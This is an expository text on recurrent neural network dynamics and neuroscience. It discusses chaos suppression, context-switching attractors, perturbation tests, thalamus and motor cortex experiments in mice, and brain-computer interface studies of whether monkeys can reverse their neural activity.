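A simulation may have to run for a long time to reveal the index. In a two-unit network, Ceni and colleagues found two starting states only 10⁻¹¹ apart that led to different responses. The two runs nearly coincided for about 230 steps before they separated, so a shorter test would have suggested that both starting states led to the same response.

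### Strong inputs and chaotic networks

A strong enough input eventually removes the influence of the starting state. Suppose every input to the tanh unit is at least 3 in size. Because 2x lies between −2 and 2, the total 2x + u is always at least 1 away from zero, where the slope is no more than 0.84. Any difference between two copies of the unit therefore shrinks by at least 16% per step.

Ceni and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of any size. Sufficiently large inputs produce an echo index of 1 whatever the recurrent weights are, as long as every unit receives input and the inputs don't nearly cancel out at any unit. This happens because the inputs saturate every unit, pushing it onto the flat part of its activation curve.

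Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that much weaker inputs can be enough. They studied untrained networks with random connections whose overall strength depends on a parameter g. In a very large network with no input, activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. Chaotic activity is irregular and stays within bounds, but tiny differences between two copies of the network grow exponentially.

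Rajan and colleagues then gave every unit a sine-wave input of the same amplitude and frequency, but started each unit's wave at a random point in its cycle. In a network of 1,000 units with g = 1.5, a 4 Hz input with an amplitude of 0.04 added a regular oscillation to the chaotic activity. At an amplitude of 0.2, the chaos disappeared and every unit followed a periodic path. The researchers also derived the transition mathematically for very large networks, treating each unit's recurrent input as random noise whose statistics had to be consistent with the activity it produced. The predicted transition agreed well with simulations of 10,000 units.

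The amplitude needed to eliminate the chaos also depended on the input's frequency. An amplitude of 0.2 was enough only between 3 and 7 Hz, while an input at 20 Hz needed an amplitude of 0.44. This is surprising because the power of the spontaneous activity is greatest at zero frequency and falls from there, with no peak at the frequency where the input is most effective.

The network's response at the input's frequency grows smoothly with the input's amplitude, so measuring that response alone would miss the transition. At the transition, the remaining variability drops to zero. Rajan and colleagues also point out that an input weaker than the network's internal feedback can still remove the chaos, so saturation is not the whole explanation.

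Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, studied networks in which only a fraction of the units receive input. If the fraction is large enough, the largest Lyapunov exponent falls steadily as the input gets stronger. Below a critical fraction, even very strong inputs can't suppress the chaos. The critical fraction depends only on how strong the chaos is without input, even across networks with different connection densities and strengths. Whether an input can make a network forget its starting state therefore depends on the fraction of units that receive it as well as on its strength.

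### A brief cue that selects a map

Forgetting the starting state is a problem for tasks where the context still matters after its cue has gone. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 units on such a task. It received two continuously varying signals and had to reproduce the first after an "on" pulse and the second after an "off" pulse. Each type of pulse came only about once every 100 steps. When the researchers switched off the pulses and ran the trained network from 100 random starting states, every run converged to one of two moving responses, one for each context. The signals kept the state moving within each response, and the pulses determined which response it was in.

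Neuroscientists have used the same idea to model navigation. In mice running along a virtual track, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, sometimes change where on the track they fire even though the track stays the same. Large groups of neurons change together, as if the brain had switched from one map of the track to another. These switches tend to coincide with brief drops in running speed. To investigate them, researchers trained recurrent networks of 248 units to estimate position on a circular track from velocity alone, while also storing which of two contexts the latest brief cue had indicated. The trained networks always identified the correct context, and their average position error after 300 steps was about 8 degrees.

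The networks' activity formed two rings, one for each context, with position along a ring corresponding to position on the track. The rings were roughly parallel copies of each other, so switching context shifted the state by a similar amount in a similar direction wherever the simulated animal was. The task didn't require this, because the position output depended on only two directions in the 248-dimensional space, and the second ring could have had almost any shape in the other 246. The shift varied somewhat with position, but the rings were much more closely aligned than chance would produce.

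The fixed points explain how the cue works. With all inputs at zero, the researchers found 988 approximate fixed points in one network. About 60% lay on the two rings, each of which stores a position like a line attractor closed into a loop. The rest lay between the rings and were unstable, mainly in the direction from one ring to the other, so they formed a boundary between the two maps. The weights set both maps and this boundary. Velocity input moves the state along a ring, and a context cue sends it across the boundary to the other ring, so the most recent cue determines which map is in use.

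This arrangement also preserves information about the network's starting state. Two copies that start at different positions and receive the same velocities should stay about the same distance apart around the ring, so the conditional Lyapunov exponent along the ring is close to zero, between the shrinking and growing cases. If the exponent were clearly negative, the network would gradually lose the information about where it started.

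The design also worked for more complicated tasks. Networks that tracked position in two dimensions developed a pair of aligned doughnut-shaped surfaces instead of rings, and networks trained with up to ten contexts developed a separate ring for each. The mouse recordings partly supported the model. In four sessions from two mice with three or four maps each, 13 of 18 pairs of maps were more closely aligned than expected by chance. The model shows that a brief context cue would be enough to switch maps, but the researchers put that cue in by hand, and nobody knows what signal, if any, plays the same role in the mice.

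### Context inputs that stay on

If the context input stays on, the network doesn't have to remember the context, and the flow field can differ between contexts. A steady input can change the flow field by pushing some units onto the flat part of their activation curves, where they hardly respond to other signals. This changes both the recurrent and input Jacobians, although the weights W and B stay the same.

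In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied macaque monkeys that had learned to base a choice on different sensory signals in different contexts. A trained recurrent network reproduced the overall activity they recorded in the prefrontal cortex. They concluded that selecting the relevant signal and accumulating it over time are two aspects of a single dynamical process in the same circuit. If so, the brain doesn't need to filter out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

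Mante later co-wrote *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, which found that a change in either the recurrent dynamics or the inputs could explain the monkey data. The change in recurrent dynamics briefly amplified the relevant input, while the changes in the inputs could be subtle. If the context changes only the inputs, the selection happens outside the prefrontal circuit, so the recordings alone don't establish the 2013 study's conclusion that it happens inside.

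In an artificial network, researchers can compare the flow fields directly. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks. A rule input indicated the task and stayed on throughout each trial, and the other inputs were also steady within each phase apart from noise. The researchers could therefore compute a separate map of fixed points for each phase.

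One task was to remember the direction of a stimulus and respond in that direction after a delay. In a network trained only on this task, the weights and inputs were the same before the stimulus and during the delay, so the fixed points were the same too, with one in the centre and a ring around it. Before the stimulus, the state went to the central point, but during the delay it went to the point on the ring that matched the remembered direction. The difference came entirely from where the state was when each phase began.

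When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated from directions that the output weights did not transmit into directions that they did, so the stored memory became a response. To check whether it was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the delay input into the response input in steps of 5% and recomputed the fixed points each time. They found a ring at every step, which suggests that the input moved an existing attractor instead of removing one and creating another.

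Driscoll and colleagues used the same blending method to compare tasks. In a second version of the memory task, the correct response was in the opposite direction from the stimulus. In a network trained on both versions, changing the rule input moved an unstable fixed point, so the same stimulus sent the state towards a different stable point. The network then used the same ring to store the response direction in both tasks. They call such a reusable piece a dynamical motif, meaning a set of fixed points and the flow around them that performs one part of a computation. Networks with many more units and no noise also shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

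Other tasks did not share motifs. One required an immediate response towards the stimulus, and another a delayed response away from it. When Driscoll and colleagues blended the rule inputs for these two tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new position, which indicates a bifurcation. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth connection would be, because they tested only the straight line between the two inputs, and a different route might have connected the fixed points smoothly. They also note that their tasks didn't involve continuously changing inputs or precisely timed rhythms, which might require dynamics that fixed points don't capture.

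Shared motifs can make new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except the opposite-direction memory task, then froze all the existing weights and trained only a new rule input, which has one adjustable number per unit. The networks learned the missing task. Networks first trained on only two other tasks, one that required opposite responses and one that required memory, learned it about as quickly. Networks with no earlier training on opposite responses learned slowly and unreliably, although some developed the missing motif through the new input alone. Training only the rule input also worked less well than full training for two tasks that required judging whether stimuli matched, each of which depended on a motif that no other task shared.

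## What happens when the state is pushed or the inputs are swapped?

A researcher with full access to an artificial network can pause it at any step, overwrite its hidden state, change its input and resume it. These interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same recordings equally well. Four of them help determine whether weights or inputs govern a trajectory, but the results of all four are easy to misread.

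### Pushing the state

We can test the effect of a push by running the network twice from the same starting state with identical inputs, adding a small vector δ to the hidden state at one step of the second run. We then measure the gap between the two runs at each later step.

If the gap between the pushed and unpushed runs persists or grows, the inputs alone don't determine the path, because both runs received the same inputs. If the gap closes, the path could come mainly from either the weights or the inputs. A network whose weights generate the path can return a pushed state to it, but a push also fades in a network where the effect of past states dies out, such as the linear unit with a = 0.1, whose path comes almost entirely from its inputs.

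To test whether the weights or the input bring a pushed network back to its usual path, a researcher can repeat the push during a stretch without input. If the unpushed network still follows its usual path and the pushed run rejoins it, the weights are responsible. If the two runs converge only while the input is on, the input is at least partly responsible.

After a push, a network's state can also return to its original path but with its timing shifted. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes recurrent networks whose activity follows a closed loop as a robot walks. After a push, the activity returned to the loop in less than half a gait cycle, but a push along the direction in which the state was already moving shifted the timing of the gait. Runs that differ only in timing stay apart when compared step by step, so it helps to also measure the distance to the nearest point on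 the original path.

### Swapping the inputs

One way to swap the inputs is to stop two recorded runs, A and B, at the same step and continue from each state twice, once with A's inputs and once with B's. If the four continuations group by input, the inputs determine this part of the trajectory, but if they group by starting state, that state and the weights that preserve it do.

The table shows where the tanh unit with self-weight 2 ends up when it starts from each of its resting states and receives a constant positive or negative input.

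| Input size and duration | From 0.96, positive | From 0.96, negative | From −0.96, positive | From −0.96, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.91 | −0.98 |
| 0.6 for 5 steps | 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.99 |
| 0.6 for 20 steps | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the upper two rows, the sign of the result depends on the starting state, and in the bottom row it depends on the input. With an input of 0.6, a researcher would attribute the result to the starting state after five steps but to the input after 20. The test's answer therefore applies only to the inputs and length of time tested. The test also doesn't show how the input changed the path.

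Interpretability researchers call this kind of replacement activation patching. They copy activations recorded in one run into another and observe how the output changes. In a recurrent network, copying the whole hidden state along with the later inputs would only reproduce the run they came from. Copying only a few units, or the state's component along one direction, is more informative because it shows which part of the state affects the output.

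### Cutting the input and exchanging networks

If the input stops partway through a run and the trajectory continues on its usual course, the weights and the state at that moment are enough to produce the rest of the trajectory. If the trajectory stops or changes course, the network needed the input, but the input may not have contained the pattern. For example, the noise in Torre and colleagues' networks was random, so it did not contain the loop, but removing it ended the movement around the loop.

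Replacing the input is more informative than removing it. If replacing the input with its average value preserves the trajectory, the input was acting as a constant drive. If neither the average nor a version with shuffled time steps preserves it, the trajectory depends on the order of the inputs.

The remaining test is to run two trained networks on each other's inputs. It is most useful for agents, because their actions affect what they receive next. A simulated fly that keeps finding an odour plume probably receives more odour than one that loses it, so a difference between their networks' internal trajectories could come from the inputs or the weights. Running the successful fly's network on the unsuccessful fly's recorded input can separate the two. If its trajectory becomes like the other network's, the inputs explain the difference, and if it keeps its original form, the weights do.

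Units in one network have no counterparts in the other, so comparing the two unit by unit would be meaningless. One can instead compare the pattern of distances between each network's states at different times. The test still can't separate the effects of the recurrent weights W from those of the input weights B, because both belong to the network that stays the same. Replaying a recording also breaks the loop between action and input, because the recorded wind doesn't change when the fly turns.

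### Chaotic networks that return to a learned path

The push test for trained networks goes back to two studies from Dean Buonomano's laboratory. *Complexity without chaos* (Laje and Buonomano, 2012) started with networks of 800 randomly connected units, with connections strong enough to make the activity chaotic. A 50-millisecond input pulse set off a complicated pattern of activity, but the same pulse produced a different pattern when the starting state differed slightly.

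Laje and Buonomano reasoned that it hardly matters which pattern such a network produces, as long as it is complex and repeatable. They therefore recorded the path that a pulse happened to produce in the untrained, noise-free network, then trained the recurrent weights to reproduce that path for two seconds.

Ten networks each received two different pulses but were trained on only one. After training, the trained pulse produced a path that correlated at 0.96 with the recorded path, even from random starting states. For the other pulse, the correlation was −0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before training, the Lyapunov exponent was about 7 per second, enough for a tiny gap between paths to grow more than a millionfold in two seconds. After training, it was indistinguishable from zero for the trained pulse and still about 3 per second for the other.

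An exponent of zero shows only that small gaps between trajectories have stopped growing. To test whether these gaps close, Laje and Buonomano trained a network to follow two paths, each started by a different input pulse. They added outputs that moved a pen, so that one path wrote the word "chaos" and the other wrote "neuron". At 300 milliseconds, well after the starting pulse had ended, they disturbed the network with a 10-millisecond pulse through a separate input connected to all the units. This distorted the handwriting, but over a few hundred milliseconds the network returned to its learned path and the writing became clearer.

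No patterned input was arriving by then, so the recurrent weights must have brought the state back. The stability also depended on how those weights were arranged. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, even though the overall distribution of weights stayed the same.

But the trained weights stabilized only some paths. Well after the two trained seconds, eight of the ten networks were chaotic again, and the untrained pulse still produced unstable paths. Training created a stable channel in a flow field that remained largely chaotic, and the input pulse determined whether the state entered that channel.

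### Spoken digits and narrow bundles

In *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goudar and Buonomano then applied the method to a task that has input only in its first phase. A spoken digit enters the network as 12 channels of sound. The input then stops, and the network has to draw the digit through three outputs, two for the pen's position and one for whether the pen touches the paper. For each digit, the researchers took the path that one recording produced in the untrained network and trained the recurrent weights to reproduce it for other recordings of the same digit.

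Networks of 4,000 units, trained on 90 recordings of spoken digits, drew the correct digit for 98.7% of 410 new recordings, including some by two unfamiliar speakers, as judged by a separate image classifier. Guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was 71% when the researchers trained the recurrent weights for the drawing phase alone, and 20% when they trained only the outputs and left the recurrent weights random.

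The recordings provide a natural input swap, because every utterance of "six" is a different input sequence. Training brought the trajectories for the same digit closer together but kept those for different digits far apart. Trajectories for the same digit converged further during the drawing phase. So the input determines which group of trajectories the network follows, and the weights reduce the differences within that group. After training on recordings that lasted 0.7, 1 and 1.4 times the original duration, a network also followed similar paths for words that lasted half or twice the original duration.

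Goudar and Buonomano also pushed the state with a 25-millisecond pulse, halfway through the word or a tenth of the way through the drawing. After a strong push during the drawing of a 3, the pen briefly left its course and then returned. Pushes during the word were less disruptive at every strength they tried, which they attribute to the stabilising effect of the incoming sound.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the sound. The researchers scored the finished drawing, and a network pushed halfway through a word had the second half of the word to recover before it started drawing. It would be fairer to measure the gap between hidden states over the same length of time in each phase.

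### Interrupting the thalamus during a reach

Nobody can overwrite the full state of a brain, but optogenetics allows a cruder version of these tests. It makes selected neurons sensitive to light, so researchers can excite or silence them with a laser. Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, used it on mice that had learned to reach for food, grab it and eat it. They asked whether the motor cortex produces the activity for a reach by itself once the reach has begun, or needs input throughout.

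In one experiment, Sauerbrei and colleagues used light to hold the motor cortex in an abnormal state, which prevented the reach from starting, and then released it. Sometimes the cortex immediately produced the activity that controls reaching, without passing through its normal initial state, and sometimes it did not produce this activity. They conclude that a difference in external inputs probably explains the two outcomes.

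The reasoning resembles the swap test, in which similar states are followed by different inputs, except that here the inputs varied naturally. It also assumes the light produced the same state each time. A researcher can guarantee this in an artificial network, but in a mouse, unrecorded neurons could have differed from trial to trial.

The researchers then interrupted input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. According to their earlier preprint, *Motor cortex is an input-driven dynamical system controlling dexterous movement*, interrupting this input at the start of a trial prevented the reach, and interrupting it at any later stage stopped the hand from progressing to the target. If the motor cortex needed input only to start the reach, it should have been able to finish the reach after the later interruptions.

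But cutting off a circuit's input removes the drive that keeps its neurons firing, as well as any pattern the input carries. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* compares its simulations with a mouse experiment in which blocking the motor thalamus reduced the average firing rate of a group of motor cortex neurons during movement from 8.4 to 2.2 spikes per second. A circuit that loses so much drive might fail to produce its usual pattern even if none of that pattern came from the input.

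Sauerbrei and colleagues also added input by stimulating the ends of the thalamic fibres in the cortex. According to the review *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”*, four light pulses per second disturbed the paw's path, ten made the paw oscillate as in a tremor, and 40 severely limited its movement. The cortical trajectories also shrank or ended early. This suggests that the timing of the input matters, although the higher frequencies also delivered more stimulation in total.

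When the researchers recorded from both regions at once, thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex each predicted how cortical activity would change next. They conclude that the circuit generating the pattern spans several strongly interacting brain regions. So "input-driven" in their title doesn't mean that the cortex passively follows the thalamus.

The effect of disrupting an input also depends on which input it is. Guo, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting cortico-cerebellar communication impairs dexterity*, stimulated the pontine nuclei, which relay signals from the cortex to the cerebellum. Most reaches still started but became less precise or less successful, and cortical activity during the movement remained largely intact. Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex*, cut the sensory nerves of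 the forelimb. The mice could still reach, but more slowly. Sensory input normally drove some of the activity in the motor cortex, but the broader changes in cortical state arose within the brain. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the thalamus supplies more than sensory feedback from the limb.

Some of the thalamus's output in turn depends on the cortex. The review *Light Up the Brain* describes an experiment in which mice had to wait before licking. Silencing the thalamus during the wait almost abolished firing in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that helps to prepare the movement. Silencing that area strongly reduced firing in the thalamus. Interrupting the thalamus therefore cuts an input in a model of the cortex alone, but breaks the recurrent circuit in a model of both regions. In the second model, the experiment is not evidence that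 inputs, rather than internal dynamics, drive the activity.

### Recovery after silencing

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced the premotor cortex of mice that were preparing a movement. Activity there differs according to the planned movement. This movement-specific activity quickly returned after the researchers silenced much of one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both hemispheres.

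After the one-sided silencing, the intact hemisphere probably supplied the information the silenced one needed to recover, although the recovery looks like a pushed network returning to its learned path. If each hemisphere could restore its activity by itself, it should also recover when both have been silenced. As with the thalamus, whether the information from the intact hemisphere counts as input depends on whether the model includes both hemispheres.

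The lack of recovery after silencing both sides doesn't rule out attractors in the premotor cortex, because silencing may have erased the memory. For example, if a push puts the tanh unit exactly at 0, its earlier value can't be recovered from its state or weights.

These results are compatible with those from the reaching mice. Li and colleagues tested whether the brain can restore a plan after a disturbance, while Sauerbrei and colleagues tested whether the motor cortex can carry out a movement after losing one of its main inputs.

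### States that the network never visits

The main objection to all these experiments is that an artificial push may put the network in a state it never enters on its own. Training shapes the flow field mostly where the network's trajectories go, so the network's response elsewhere may reveal little about how it normally works.

Random pushes are especially likely to have this problem. If a network has N units and its activity stays within k dimensions, on average only k/N of a random push's squared length lies within those dimensions. In Sussillo and Barak's averaging network, the memory occupied a two-dimensional sheet in a 100-dimensional space, so on average 98% of a random push's squared length would disappear quickly, and the network would seem to correct almost any disturbance. A push of the same size along the sheet would change the stored values, and the change would persist.

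Testing a network only with artificial disturbances can also make it look less robust than it is. In another experiment with spoken digits, Goudar and Buonomano compared the natural variation between recordings with two artificial kinds of the same size. One shuffled the directions of the natural variation, and the other used directions in which the recordings didn't vary. All three caused similarly large deviations in the untrained network. After training, the recurrent connections counteracted the natural variation but not the artificial kinds.

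Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, distinguish between pushes within and outside the intrinsic manifold, the low-dimensional subspace that holds most of a population's activity during a familiar task. Electrical and optogenetic stimulation generally push activity outside it unless researchers design them to stay within. Staying within is difficult in animals because it generally requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision. Researchers can instead change the task, for instance by moving a visual target while the animal is reaching for it. This disturbance arrives through the senses and is more likely to produce natural activity, but it changes the input as well as the state.

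In an artificial network, a researcher can match the pushes to natural variability. Across many ordinary runs, compute the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states at the step where the push will occur. In a direction given by a unit vector v, the standard deviation of the state is

σ(v) = √(vᵀΣv)

A push of one standard deviation along a direction v is δ = σ(v) v. It is large in directions where the state normally varies a lot and close to zero where the state hardly varies. Choosing v among the directions of greatest variance keeps the push in the region that the network uses. The choice of direction can affect the result considerably. In the walking robots' networks, pushes along the dominant directions of activity produced larger responses and spread to other groups of units.

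Another method is to push the state of run A towards a state that the network actually visited in run B:

x_A + α(x_B − x_A)

At α = 1, the network is in a state it has visited before, but intermediate values of α may put it in states it has never visited. For example, the tanh unit rests at −0.96 or 0.96 and never settles at the halfway point, 0, in normal use. Even at α = 1, B's state and A's next input may never have occurred together, so the researcher should check that similar pairs of state and input occur in ordinary runs. Natural variability can replace artificial pushes if a statistical model can separate its effects from those of the inputs.

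Natural pushes test only the disturbances that the network already meets. Shenoy and Kao point out that pushes outside the manifold can reveal dynamics in unexplored directions. Those dynamics may play no part in the trained task, but they matter for reachability because a new input could drive the state into the same region.

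## Can an animal make its neural activity run backwards?

Electrical and optical stimulation tend to push a brain into states that it never enters by itself. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem by having the animal change its own activity. Electrodes record neurons firing in the motor cortex, a computer converts the firing into cursor movement, and the animal earns a reward when the cursor reaches a target. Because the experimenters write the conversion rule, they know which activity would move the cursor to the target and can see whether the animal produces it. The grant abstract for one such project, NIH's *CRCNS* (2020), describes the interface as a way to perturb neural activity "by harnessing the animal's volition".

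If the connections within the motor cortex fix the order of its activity patterns, an animal should have great difficulty producing the same patterns in another order, even for a reward. If the patterns instead follow signals from elsewhere in the brain, and the animal can rearrange those signals, it should be able to learn the new order.

### From spikes to a moving cursor

The basic method comes from Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*. They recorded 85 to 91 "neural units" in the primary motor cortex of each of two rhesus macaques, where a unit means all the spikes that one electrode picked up. Every 45 milliseconds, the computer counted each unit's spikes and updated the cursor's velocity in two stages. It first reduced the counts to ten numbers, or factors, each of which measures one way in which many units tend to rise and fall together. It then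 converted the ten factors into a horizontal and a vertical velocity. Both stages fit into one rule:

v(t) = M₁ v(t−1) + M₂ s(t)

In this rule, called the decoder, s(t) is the list of spike counts, rescaled so that units with high and low firing rates are comparable, and v(t) is the cursor's velocity. M₁ carries over part of the previous velocity, which keeps the cursor's movement smooth, and M₂ combines the two stages.

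The ten factors span the intrinsic manifold, which Sadtler and colleagues estimated afresh each day from 80 calibration trials. They used ten as a working choice, though the best-fitting number varied between 4 and 16 from day to day and averaged about ten.

Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers replaced the decoder so that success required different neural activity. This change, called decoder remapping, can require the animal either to reuse its usual activity patterns or to produce new ones. For example, if the first two of three neurons always fire at the same rate, the activity of all three stays on a plane, which is the intrinsic manifold. If the cursor's speed used to depend on neuron 3 and now depends on the sum of neurons 1 and 2, the animal only has to learn which of its usual patterns moves the cursor. But if the speed now depends on the difference between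 neurons 1 and 2, the cursor won't move until the animal learns to fire them at different rates.

Sadtler and colleagues made a new decoder within the manifold by shuffling the ten factors, and one outside it by shuffling the neural units. Monkey J typically used the original decoder for 400 trials, a new one for 600 and the original again for 200. Monkey L had somewhat fewer trials.

Performance dropped after either change. It recovered over the session with a within-manifold decoder but stayed poor with an outside-manifold decoder. The difference was clear in both monkeys, across 42 sessions with within-manifold decoders and more than 50 with outside-manifold decoders. When the original decoder returned, monkeys that had been using a within-manifold decoder were briefly worse at the familiar task, as one would expect if they had learned something new. There was no such after-effect following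 an outside-manifold decoder.

To test whether the outside-manifold decoders were harder for some other reason, Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds for how much they hurt performance at first, how far they had turned from the original decoder, and how much each unit's preferred direction of movement would have to change. For monkey L, they also matched the number of possible decoders the animal might have to search through. The monkeys' hands hardly moved with either kind, so arm movements don't explain the difference.

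### Old patterns, new uses

Members of the same team later used 48 sessions from three animals to examine how the monkeys had learned the within-manifold decoders. A monkey could have produced new patterns that moved the cursor faster under the new decoder. It could also have increased the variation along factors that the new decoder had weakened. Or it could have kept its old patterns and used them for different movements, so that a pattern that once moved the cursor left now helped move it up.

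The researchers calculated what each strategy would look like, then measured how far each pattern after learning lay from the nearest patterns before learning. The monkeys had kept nearly the same patterns and reassigned them. New patterns within the manifold would have let them reach the targets much faster, but their speed was close to the best that the old patterns allowed.

The activity for each direction changed far more than a modest use of new patterns would have required, which fits a reassignment better. New patterns could have produced the same improvement by shifting that activity only about 15% of the way towards the ideal. The team also found faint signs of new patterns and suggested that these might matter more over days or weeks.

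The team could not tell whether learning had altered the connections within the motor cortex or the inputs to it. They thought the inputs more likely, because new connections would probably have changed the repertoire. Learning that changes a network's inputs, or their weights, but leaves the recurrent weights alone is called input plasticity. Network models of decoder learning can test this explanation directly, because a modeller can freeze the recurrent weights.

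If this interpretation is right, a session with a brain-computer interface tests which neural activity the animal can produce with the inputs it can send to the motor cortex, while the recurrent weights stay roughly the same for an hour or two. A failure shows that the inputs the animal tried could not produce the required activity, though other inputs might have.

### Why the order matters

Neither experiment tested the order of the patterns. An animal with a fixed repertoire might still be able to produce its patterns in any order. Reversal is a good test of this because it requires only patterns that the animal has just produced.

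The test depends on what the screen shows, as the frictionless pendulum from earlier illustrates. If the pendulum swings out to 10 centimetres on either side, its position at successive quarter-swings is 10, 0, −10, 0 and 10. The list is the same backwards, so nobody could tell from the position alone which way time was running. But when velocity is plotted against position, the loop always runs clockwise, because the position can only increase while the velocity is positive and decrease while the velocity is negative.

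Recorded brain activity raises the same difficulty. Showing ten factors on a flat screen requires projecting them onto two dimensions, and some projections hide the direction of travel. With such a projection, a monkey could satisfy the task by moving the cursor back and forth without reversing its neural activity. The experimenters need a projection in which the outward and return paths differ, and they need to reward the animal for its neural activity in that projection. An ordinary velocity decoder is a poor choice because the cursor's position is a running total of past velocities, smoothed further by carried-over velocity, so the cursor can retrace its path even when the neural state doesn't.

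A path may be impossible to reverse because the system's dynamics rule it out for every input, or because an input that would reverse it easily isn't available. The pendulum is an example of the first. No push, however strong, can send its state anticlockwise, because a force changes the position only by changing the velocity. An observer who sees only failed attempts can't tell which reason applies.

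### Asking monkeys to go the wrong way

Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart, Erinn Grigsby and colleagues reported the experiment in 2025, in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*. They started from network models that make decisions or store memories, in which activity commonly follows stereotyped sequences that run in one direction, as when a state follows the flow field to an attractor. In *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, Pecchia credits the idea to the physicist John Hopfield and notes that nobody had known whether brains use such paths. Degenhart told her that if connections among neurons shape how their activity unfolds, animals should find it difficult to change the sequence when challenged to.

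The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded from the motor cortex of rhesus monkeys and gave them real-time feedback of their own neural activity. The monkeys had to move a cursor in ways that followed the natural sequence of that activity and in ways that departed from it, including backwards and sideways. They had feedback to guide them and a reward for succeeding, but they could not depart from the sequence. Aaron Batista, who led the work with Byron Yu, said that it was "nearly impossible for them".

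Asking an animal to reverse its neural activity is more informative than asking it to follow a sideways path. A sideways path may pass through patterns that the animal never produces, so failure could have the same cause as failure with an outside-manifold decoder. Reversal avoids this problem, at least when the animal has to retrace a path it has just taken.

Reversing a path on a two-dimensional display is easier than reversing the neural activity completely. With ten factors, the animal would succeed with any path whose projection onto the display ran backwards, whatever happened in the other eight dimensions. An animal that fails has found none of these paths, which is a stronger result than failing to retrace one path exactly.

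How strong this evidence is depends on how large a deviation "nearly" allows. If the connections dominated and the animal could add only a weak input, its activity should bend slightly towards the demanded path without reaching it. A small bend would therefore support the idea of a constraint, and its size would indicate how strong an input the animal could produce. The absence of a bend would be harder to interpret, because the animal might not have been trying.

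### What the failure implies

Pecchia presents the result as support for the view that neural circuitry imposes these sequences. Batista goes further and calls the experiment a direct causal test. The argument depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

We first have to assume that the monkeys understood the task and wanted to succeed. Visual feedback and reward make this plausible, as does the earlier work in which monkeys learned unfamiliar within-manifold decoders in a single session for a juice reward. But discovering how to produce a sequence is harder than understanding a target. Each step of a reversed path is useful only if the earlier steps went right, so an animal learning by trial and error might rarely get far enough to notice that it was improving.

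Apart from its order, the demanded path must also have been one the animal could produce. Reversal largely ensures this, for the reasons above.

The argument depends most on the premise that the animal could vary the inputs to its motor cortex widely enough. The animal cannot set the state of its motor cortex directly and can only change it through signals from other neurons. If those signals can take only a few forms, the animal may be unable to produce the reversed sequence even though the connections in its motor cortex would permit it. Calculating which inputs a reversal would need is a problem for control theory, and in an artificial network researchers can supply those inputs.

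Suppose the motor cortex has no dynamics of its own and simply follows its input, so that reversing the input would reverse its activity. If the input comes from a region that always runs through its own sequence in the same order, the motor cortex will do so too, and the monkey will fail in the same way. The constraint would be real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the motor cortex rather than to the region that supplies its input.

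*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes monkeys whose arms received a sudden load while they held a posture. Activity rotated through a regular sequence in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the sense of limb position. The sequence in the motor cortex could therefore partly reflect incoming signals that already follow a regular sequence. Feedback from a moving arm is a less likely source during interface control, because the hands moved so little in Sadtler and colleagues' sessions, but the motor cortex has many other inputs.

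Whether such cases count against Pecchia's claim depends on how much of the brain "circuitry" includes, as with the thalamus experiments. The result doesn't establish the claim for the connections among motor cortical neurons alone. Batista's description of the test as causal has a similar limit. The experimenters manipulated the animals' task and rewards, which didn't change the order of the activity, but they didn't manipulate a connection or an input to the motor cortex.

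### Would more practice help?

The amount of practice is another reason for caution. The University of Pittsburgh says the monkeys failed even after extended practice, but Yu gave Pecchia a more precise limit, saying the sequences are "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale". He said a change in the sequences would presumably mean the animal had learned a new skill or was performing a new computation.

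In a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) is also careful to specify a timescale, writing that the temporal dynamics of neural populations cannot change rapidly. She compares the constraint to the plateau that a tennis player reaches after hours of practising a serve. She takes the result to suggest that neural dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. Her reading is more cautious than Batista's and fits the evidence better.

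Longer training may make a difference. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that animals might learn outside-manifold decoders over several days, perhaps because the intrinsic manifold would expand or turn. In 2019, Oby and colleagues reported that new patterns of neural activity do emerge with long-term learning. New patterns differ from new sequences, but it would be surprising if days of training could produce new patterns and never new sequences.

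If a monkey did learn to reverse its neural activity after a week, the original account could still be right. A week is long enough for connections within the motor cortex to change, and if they had changed, the success would support the idea that the old connections had prevented the reversal. But the monkey might instead have learned to send new inputs through the same connections. Testing whether the natural sequence had also changed would help decide between these explanations. If the monkey could still produce the old sequence with its old inputs, new inputs would be the simpler explanation.

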